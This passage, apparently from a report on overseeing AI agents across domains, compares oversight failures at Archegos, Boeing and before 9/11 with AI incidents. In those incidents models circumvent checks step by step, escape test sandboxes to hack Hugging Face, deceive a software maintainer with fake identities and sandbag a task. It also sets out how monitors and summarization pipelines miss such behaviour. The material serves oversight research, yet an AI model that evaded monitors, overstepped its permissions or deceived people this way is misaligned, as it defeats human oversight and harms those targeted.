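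Sector-by-sector oversight can also work if harm shows early in one domain. In the formal argument, harm happens after all the approvals, but many harms build up gradually. If a few pharmacies ran short in the second month, a medicines regulator could ration the stock without knowing about the trades. This works only if the harm is visible, slow and still reversible when someone notices it. The "flash crash" of 2010 happened too fast for this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of market value in minutes, and how people restored stability only after the fall.

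An overseer who can ask about purpose can learn about more than their own part of the plan. If the finance office asks why the group needs a larger hedge, an honest answer is that demand for the medicine is about to rise. If the office then asks why demand will rise, the answer leads to the new protocols, so two questions give it much of the information that a pooled record would.

Identity checks are a poor substitute for such questions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends know-your-customer checks for AI services, with safeguards on new anonymous accounts that providers can lift for business customers. These checks establish who is acting and help a provider cut off someone it catches misusing a system, but a well-known hospital group would pass them easily. Even a question about purpose may reveal little. A finance director who had split the plan into separate tasks could lie.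 If nobody intended the shortage, the group would truthfully answer that it wants to reduce the cost of care.

### How many serious plans lack a chokepoint?

If nearly every serious plan has a chokepoint, governments could guard those steps and leave the rest to sector regulators. Chokepoints may be this common because severe harm often requires something scarce. The physical barriers to biological weapons that Wang and colleagues mention are an example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences, so that the resources and skills needed for severe harm remain hard to obtain even with AI assistance.

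Defenders also have more than one chance to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from an AI model with hacking skills, through an attack, to consequences such as disrupted supply chains. Without seeing the whole path, developers can limit the model's abilities, potential victims can improve their defences, and others can prepare to contain the damage.

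The opposing view is that harmful outcomes usually have several routes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but they say that any claim about overall risk also requires examining alternative routes and shared weaknesses. Spera's framework makes this more precise with the minimal unsafe set, a combination of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Blocking one capability stops every dangerous combination only if that capability belongs to all the minimal unsafe sets, and each new route makes it less likely that they have one in common.

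Some harms may have no decisive step. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by one superintelligent system with an accumulative one, in which many AI systems cause local disruptions that weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. In the accumulative case, no single application is an immediate existential threat. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly suggest that people could gradually lose control of important decisions as they grow more dependent on AI, without one decisive incident.

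These works contain scenarios, models and simulations, but no count of how many serious plans have a chokepoint. A fair count would be hard because the plans that come to mind most easily probably have an obvious dangerous ingredient, such as a pathogen. Chokepoints seem most plausible where a plan needs rare materials or a large physical operation. They seem less plausible where it needs only ordinary contracts, payments and software, and different combinations of these could produce the same result.

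Accumulative harm is weaker support for cross-domain monitoring than it first appears, because it can come from many systems with different goals. When it does, there is no cross-domain plan to find. A monitor that followed one agent would detect only that agent's small contribution, as with the twenty hospital groups whose agents favoured the same drug. Detecting the total harm would require statistics about whole markets and populations.

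## Have separate overseers missed combined dangers before?

The hospital group is invented, but official inquiries have examined real disasters in which several overseers each had part of the information. Three of the best documented are the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the attacks of September 2001. None involved an AI agent, and in each case the overseers worked in one broad field, such as banking or aviation, and differed mainly in employer or speciality. The cases are therefore evidence about divided oversight in general, and a plan that crossed from medicine into finance would probably be harder to spot.

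### Archegos, 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It bet heavily on a few companies, especially the media group ViacomCBS, with financing from several banks. Most of its bets at Credit Suisse were swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client if a share's price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client also deposits margin, a sum that protects the bank if the client can't pay.

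In the week of 22 March 2021, the shares fell and Archegos ran out of cash. Hetzner (2021) put the banks' combined losses at $10 billion. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion of that, and Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*.

Each bank saw its own contracts with Archegos. Regulators saw less, because American rules did not then require Archegos to disclose positions held through swaps. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which its board commissioned from outside lawyers, shows that staff inside the bank also had different information. A risk unit within the trading business talked to Archegos regularly, while a separate credit department had confidential figures on Archegos's wealth and cash that the traders couldn't see.

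None of the banks knew the total size of Archegos's positions until 25 March, the day before they declared it in default. Archegos then told them that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9–10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse's share had been about $20 billion earlier that month, roughly a sixth of the total.

Archegos knew the total, and Credit Suisse thinks the firm probably deceived the bank about it. A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. But the bank's credit department knew that Archegos held large positions in the same shares at other banks. In February 2021 one of its analysts warned colleagues that if those banks demanded more margin, Archegos might have to sell. The department didn't insist on details from Archegos or raise the point in March with the committee that reviewed risky clients.

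Credit Suisse's own records also contained plenty of warning. In July 2020 a test showed that the bank could lose $828 million on Archegos in a market crash, against a limit of $250 million. The trading business then persuaded the risk staff to use a milder test, and Archegos exceeded the limit on that one too. In February 2021 software engineers calculated that applying the bank's normal rules for share loans to the swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. In March the committee settled on a fallback demand of $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March Archegos withdrew $2.4 billion of spare margin from the bank.

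Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven parts of the bank whose job included watching for the kind of risk Archegos posed. The lawyers who investigated concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* objects that even a thorough investigation of this kind can't replace a regulator's verdict. Regulators broadly agreed with the lawyers, though. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank £87 million and the US Federal Reserve fined it $268.5 million, both for poor risk management.

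Afterwards the bank capped its clients' positions, set minimum margins and strict deadlines for correcting breaches, and dismissed many of the staff involved. Those changes covered only that bank's conduct, so they gave nobody a view across banks. That view came partly from American rules written years earlier, which required dealers to start reporting such swaps in November 2021 to central databases open to the securities regulator. The regulator also proposed public reports of very large swap positions, but did not adopt the rule.

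### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured that angle, but MCAS relied on only one. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

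After the second crash the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes several groups with partial knowledge:

- The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers. It had delegated much of the checking, eventually including safety documents on MCAS, to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The description of MCAS was scattered among several documents, many of them revisions of papers on the previous 737.
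- The FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS, because the draft flight manual no longer mentioned it.
- Reviewers of a modified aircraft look at each change and at whatever the change affects. The angle sensor was an old part and MCAS did not alter it, so it fell outside their review, although MCAS depended on it.
- Boeing's engineers had analysed the safety of an early version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. During flight tests they extended it to low speeds, but the review team found no new safety analysis.

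Nobody had assessed MCAS together with its sensor and the pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move just over one degree in that time, which a pilot could easily correct. Boeing also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct each in turn. But a failed sensor set off other cockpit warnings at the same time, and Boeing took too little account of how these would distract the pilots. On the Lion Air flight of October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

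Boeing and some FAA staff had the separate facts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information on MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups" in such small pieces that its implications were hard to recognise. The team believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger. So reviewers still had to work out the danger from the facts and could not have found it by searching the files.

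The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that on the day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain wrote the warnings in the maintenance log but left out the remedy, so the next crew never learned of it.

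The Boeing 737 MAX is an imperfect example of a design that passes every check and is still dangerous, because some of the separate checks may have failed. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations themselves were at fault. But in a fact sheet on a reform bill, the committee also wrote that relying on a single sensor broke an FAA requirement (House Transportation Committee, 2020), and the international team doubted whether the aircraft met several rules.

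The FAA grounded the MAX until Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep. FAA (2021) treated the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. The agency also appointed an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesign, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Members of the international team wanted a broader change, in which reviewers would assume that any modification affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, until someone shows otherwise. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command.

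### The September 2001 attacks

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), written by a bipartisan commission, describes what two agencies knew before the hijackings of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. In January 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) followed two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that Mihdhar had a US visa. In March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not ask for either man to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both took part in the attacks.

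The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had other relevant information. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist whose flight instructors had become suspicious of him. Intelligence agencies were meanwhile receiving many reports that al-Qaeda planned something large.

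Nobody connected the two men, the flight students and the general warnings. The commission found that no official ran the case with the power to get information from every agency. Rules known as "the wall" limited contact between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, and staff often thought the rules were stricter than they were. When the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar in August 2001, it treated the search as routine, and an analyst who had misread the rules kept experienced criminal investigators out of it.

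The agencies held these clues, but as far as the commission could tell, none of them knew the date, the targets or the method. The commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot and said nobody could know whether taking them would have stopped it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center to bring the agencies' information together. States and cities set up "fusion centres" to pool local records.

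### Missing data or failure to act?

A pooled record would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others. It would have helped most before September 2001, because the CIA had a fact that the FBI lacked for well over a year. Yet the FBI already had both the Phoenix warning and the Minneapolis arrest in its own files, and headquarters didn't link them.

A complete archive at Boeing and the FAA would have recorded the connection between MCAS and the sensor, but someone would still have had to ask what would happen if the sensor failed while the pilots were busy with other alarms. That was a job for a reviewer responsible for the whole aircraft, which the international team recommended.

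Credit Suisse is the strongest counterexample to the idea that more data will solve the problem. The bank had the data, the authority to demand more margin on three days' notice, and months in which to do it. It also had a specialist team for this type of risk, but nobody consulted it. Staff were unwilling to act because they feared that Archegos would take its business to another bank. A combined view could have helped indirectly. A regulator who saw every bank's position might have made them all raise their margins together, so that no bank would have lost the client by acting first. But that could also have set off the forced sales that the bank's analyst worried about.

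### The hindsight objection

Missed warnings often look clearer in hindsight, which complicates inquiries of this kind. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence, described this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, including a request that the consulate in Honolulu report where ships lay in the harbour. The request's meaning seemed obvious after the attack, but at the time Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia. In Wohlstetter's account, the analysts had plenty of relevant clues, which she called signals, but only someone who already knew the outcome could easily separate them from the irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise.

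The 9/11 Commission quoted Roberta Wohlstetter's point that warning signs are easier to pick out after an attack, and admitted that it too had the benefit of hindsight. Her objection applies most strongly to the Phoenix warning, which was one of a great many reports that summer. The failure to put Mihdhar on a watchlist is different, because a known al-Qaeda associate with an American visa deserved attention whatever he was planning.

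Her objection is weaker where people had decided beforehand what would count as a warning. Credit Suisse set its limits before Archegos exceeded them, and the analyst complained at the time. Boeing's own instructions for safe design ranked removing a hazard above relying on pilots to cope with it, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the work on MCAS did not follow them. The review team already knew about the crashes, so its belief that a further analysis would have exposed the danger is more open to doubt.

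Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. Inquiries begin with a disaster, so a client who breaks a limit and then pays in full doesn't prompt one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that airliners worldwide had recently averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and says the FAA's certification process played a major part in that record. These three disasters prove that divided overseers can miss a combined danger, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

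### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI agent's actions are much easier to record than a person's. The Lion Air captain had to remember what to write in the log, whereas software that controls an agent's tools can save every command automatically. If Archegos had traded through one agent with a complete log, a regulator with access to it could have added up the firm's positions without asking Hwang. But a log of actions doesn't necessarily reveal their purpose. Credit Suisse's experience also suggests that a deployer could read an alarming log and still hesitate to confront a valuable customer.

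Overseers of AI would also have far less time. Archegos was over its limits for about a year, the certification of the MAX took nearly five, and Mihdhar and Hazmi first entered the United States 20 months before the attacks. Credit Suisse's risk committees were using data four to six weeks old, but an agent that works through software might finish in minutes, as the trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. After that crash, American regulators ordered a shared database of trades.

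The volume of records would also make warning signs harder to spot. Credit Suisse found that some senior staff struggled to absorb the number of reports they received, and its risk analysts were each responsible for more and more clients. Thousands of agents that each take thousands of steps a day would produce more records than any human team could read, so a program would have to do most of the sorting.

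An organisation that replaces several specialists with one AI agent also loses people who might raise the alarm, as some did in all three cases. An analyst at Credit Suisse objected to how the bank was managing Archegos, FBI agents in two cities reported their suspicions about flight students, and the House Transportation Committee says Boeing never properly addressed many technical concerns during the MAX's design. The organisations involved mostly failed to act on these warnings.

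## Have AI systems already done this?

People made the decisions behind Archegos, the 737 MAX and the September 2001 attacks. Since late 2025, AI companies and a British government laboratory have published accounts of AI agents that combined many small steps into something harmful or forbidden. To match the hospital group's case fully, an agent's steps would have to serve one goal, fall in several domains, pass review in each, and do damage in combination. Each account meets some of these conditions, but all of them come from computing, so one well-informed security team could have judged nearly every step.

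### Steps that looked acceptable one at a time

The closest match to the joint-harm argument comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model that could work on one task for very long periods. Many controls on such systems examine individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones.

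In one session, the model noticed while solving a problem that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the servers behind the evaluation. When an automated check blocked the first attempt, the model worked around the check in several steps. According to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable by itself, although nobody would have approved the outcome.

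The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was working around the check. Anyone who read those comments would have understood the plan without piecing the steps together. The case is good evidence that a check on single actions can miss a sequence, but anyone who looked at this whole sequence would have recognised it easily.

OpenAI also describes a more obvious breach. Staff told the model to post some results only in the company's chat system, but it followed a public contest's instructions instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated test environment, then published the results on a public website, where other contestants picked up the method. Publishing was itself forbidden, so overseers could have recognized the breach without a combined view. A monitor that followed the whole session might still have noticed the hour of attempts before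 the results were posted.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads each session as it unfolds and can pause it. Staff then replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged all the misses to be of low severity. A stricter reviewer might have given a higher rating to one miss, in which the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to its user's colleagues.

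This is weak evidence about how well trajectory monitoring works. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. Every replay also started from a situation that had already gone wrong, so the test couldn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

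### A human plan, handed to the AI in pieces

The invented finance director split a plan into separate tasks and never mentioned its purpose. Real attackers did much the same, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

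The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to separate Claude agents without explaining the wider purpose. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results, so no agent needed to know the plan.

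Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which stolen data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated some findings and occasionally invented credentials.

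The campaign therefore shows that a person can divide a harmful plan so that an AI carries out the parts, but it is not evidence that an AI would form such a plan itself. The targets belonged to several sectors, but the activity was hacking in every case. Anthropic's account also names no victims and includes no logs, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and it needed another ten days to map the campaign's full extent. It could connect the tasks because they all ran through its service. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so if the attackers had spread their tasks among several companies' models, each company would have seen only part of the campaign.

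### Many agents: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in an isolated environment. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Some agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, and a large group of them later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

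In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. They assumed that an automated grader would check their records for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

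OpenAI had several chances to stop this. OpenAI's technical report, from August 2026, gives the sequence:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another. An internal team noticed this, and some forbidden internet access, at around the end of the month.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
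- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had put the store out of action, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the weakness they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new message board by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Like the FBI in 2001, OpenAI had relevant facts in different parts of the organisation. The decision on 27 June was more like Credit Suisse's, since the responders already knew what the agents were doing.

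Neither company could explain the attack from its own records alone. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating what had looked like a separate problem, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. These overlapping findings are the clearest example in any of these cases of two organisations' records revealing something together.

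Wijk and colleagues then traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which gave a joint view of the agents. They found a division of labour that would be hard to see in any one trajectory. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A reviewer who read only one of those runs might have taken it for an ordinary failure. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

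Even so, closer monitoring of single agents might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of model reasoning on internal coding and paid less attention to research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the action-by-action review it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried. Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Many individual steps were therefore alarming on their own, so the incident is a weaker example of a dangerous plan made of harmless-looking parts than its scale suggests.

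OpenAI made those claims about its own products and in hindsight. Its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly longer period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their work therefore does not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May.

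The investigators also had only six days on site to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Anyone who relies on an AI to read pooled logs will have a similar problem.

### Hacking combined with pressure on a person

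In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that it had found a more varied combination in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of AISI's runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents do this in general, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, under conditions that ordinary users don't have.

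That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a plan that crosses domains, because the agent combined technical work with deceiving a person. A code reviewer and a moderator looking for fake accounts would each have seen only one part, but either could have objected to that part, since malicious code and fake accounts are both forbidden. The plan also needed the maintainer's approval, and that requirement stopped it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

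Another agent's plan extended beyond its own run. It left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts, so a reviewer with only a later run's log could not have seen where the accounts came from.

AISI did not monitor the runs in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They are still unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound.

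### How close do these cases come?

| Incident | Whose plan was it? | Kinds of activity | How the steps looked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | The model's, to complete a user's task | Software | Acceptable, according to OpenAI |
| GTG-1002 | Human attackers' | Hacking | Like routine security tests |
| Hugging Face attack | The agents', to pass their tests | Hacking by a large group | Often plainly forbidden |
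| AISI's tests | The agent's, to complete its task | Hacking and deceiving people | Forbidden in the serious cases |

Most elements of the feared scenario have therefore occurred in at least one case. An AI has reached a forbidden result through acceptable-looking steps, people have hidden a plan from the AI that carried it out, and agents have cooperated without permission. But no case in the table combines harmless-looking steps with several domains, and none crossed from medicine into finance or laboratory research. On this evidence, the hospital group's plan is a plausible extension of known behaviour, but nobody has yet documented one like it.

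The lack of a documented case would be stronger evidence that none has occurred if someone were looking for one. Computer-security staff or the AI's developer discovered all four incidents, usually because they noticed unusual traffic or long-running activity on systems they already monitored. A plan made up of treatment protocols, supply contracts and research rankings would not produce either of those signs.

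Incident reports might not reveal it either. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the EU's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents, as they stood in January, for assuming that one system causes harm in one event. On their reading, even the GTG-1002 campaign would not clearly have been reportable, because its effect built up over many small tasks. They also mention pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to one another, without explicit coordination. They were campaigning to change the draft, so they had reason to stress its gaps, but the survey of twenty jurisdictions found a similar gap in incident reporting.

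The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overseers would notice one cross-domain plan in twenty and that three such plans had already happened. The chance that all three went unnoticed would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

The absence of reports also has an innocent explanation, which is that the assistants and single-job agents DRCF described mostly lacked the opportunity to carry out such plans. Probably very few organisations let one agent influence treatment, money and research together. The harm might also be obvious, since pharmacists would certainly notice a shortage, though they might never connect it with an AI. If lack of opportunity is the main reason for the absence of reports, that absence will become less reassuring as organisations give agents wider authority.

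### Can agents carry out plans this long?

METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, succeeds half the time on 3.5-minute tasks, and GPT-5, from August 2025, on 214-minute tasks. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

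The hospital group's plan took a year, but most of that year would be spent waiting. The agent's work consists of shorter jobs, such as revising a protocol, drafting a contract or ranking research proposals, and many of these would take a person less than sixteen hours, or about two working days. METR's tasks come mostly from software, where success is easier to score, so its results are a poor guide to whether an agent could persuade a clinical committee or pursue one aim for months.

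A success rate of one half is also low for a plan in which every step must succeed. If three independent steps each had even odds, all three would succeed only one time in eight. An agent can improve those odds by retrying steps where failure has minor consequences, and a plan can outlast the agent that started it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent read them and took over the work.

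## How would a monitor follow an AI across domains?

A monitor can recognise a cross-domain plan only if it reads enough of the agent's work together. AI developers usually have another AI model read the records first and pass anything suspicious to a person. Existing methods differ mainly in how much they review at once, from a single exchange to the activity of many users. Developers built them to catch hacking, fraud and other misuse, which a slow medicine shortage does not resemble.

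### Scoring one interaction

The standard tool is a classifier, a program that reads one interaction (a request and the AI's response) and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Classifiers take little compute and can work while the agent is running. Anthropic added one after its agents reached live systems during tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, and if it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

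A classifier works well when a single action is bad enough to reveal the harm. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, February 2025) describes a case where one action isn't enough. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

Suppose the classifier gives every such click a score of 0.01. A tester's thousand clicks and a fraudster's thousand clicks then have identical scores, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two users apart. The scores leave out what differs between them, such as whose adverts they clicked. The hospital group's contracts and protocols would get low scores for the same reason.

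Developers also train classifiers on particular harms, so an unexpected harm may score low. People could read the traffic that the classifiers pass, but Sumers and colleagues consider that impractical at this scale and a threat to privacy.

### Reading a whole task

A trajectory monitor reads an AI's sequence of steps. OpenAI built one after a model split a login token in two to get it past a scanner. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt less.

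This monitor would detect little in the hospital group's case, because the agent broke no instruction and crossed no boundary anyone had set. If the finance director was behind the plan, he would receive the alert as the user and could dismiss it. A monitor for cross-domain plans would also need to alert someone outside the task.

The plan also runs through several tasks, in January, March and May, each with its own trajectory. To connect them, a monitor would have to read whatever passes between tasks, such as the agent's saved notes. A case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), retold in the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), shows why. In a safety experiment, several Claude agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that seemed harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings, stopped looking for new methods, and wrote in the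 notebook that it would only polish the old ones. Later agents followed its example. The automated scores for their work stayed normal, and three days passed before someone noticed the slow progress and opened the notebook.

A monitor that read the notebook could have caught this much sooner, because the agents had recorded their decision openly. Agents with something to hide might not do so.

Monitors often read a model's written reasoning too, which is useful only if the reasoning is honest. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes training errors that let the grading system see this reasoning, so training could reward a model for reasoning that scored well. The errors affected up to 5.1% of the relevant training for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning.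 This comparison is suggestive at most, because it covers only a few models and they differ in other ways.

Many monitors read transcripts only after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use this offline monitoring on agents that do the companies' internal work. AI monitors flag suspicious transcripts, and people then judge these and decide what to do. A delay of a few days would hardly matter for a plan that takes a year, but if the plan takes minutes, an offline monitor could only help to explain the damage.

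### Summaries of summaries

A year of an agent's work is too much for a language model to read in one go. The method that Sumers and colleagues call hierarchical summarization shortens it in stages. Anthropic developed it for the launch of Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024, and it works like this:

1. **Interaction summary.** A model reads one request and response, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and include images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers the user's intent, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
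2. **Usage summary.** Hundreds of these summaries fit into one reading. The model combines them into a report on the overall pattern, with a breakdown of the kinds of use and an analysis of possible harms.
3. **Harm tier.** The instructions define levels of harm and give examples of each. The model assigns the activity to a level, which determines what people look at.
4. **Citations.** The model points to the interactions that best support its conclusions.
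5. **Human review.** A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

A thousand summaries that each mention a click on an advert would make a click farm fairly easy to spot. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harms missing from its list, which is how it flagged some users' attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

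Anthropic's staff checked the interaction summaries against the originals, using both real traffic and staged attacks. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. These are good results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since replaced. But at 98%, about six summaries in a batch of 300 would leave out something important.

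The check on usage summaries, which matter more for cross-domain plans, was weaker. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable in practice but published no figures. They compared the harm tiers with the judgement of reviewers who had first read the summary. If the summary left out a harm, the reviewer would probably have missed it too, and the comparison would have counted the harm tier and the reviewer's judgement as agreeing.

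### The hospital group's agent, in summary

Anthropic usually groups interactions by user. In the hospital group, a doctor, a buyer and a research manager might all give the agent work, and separate usage summaries for each of them would split up the plan much as the committees did. The monitor would have to group interactions by agent or by organisation instead.

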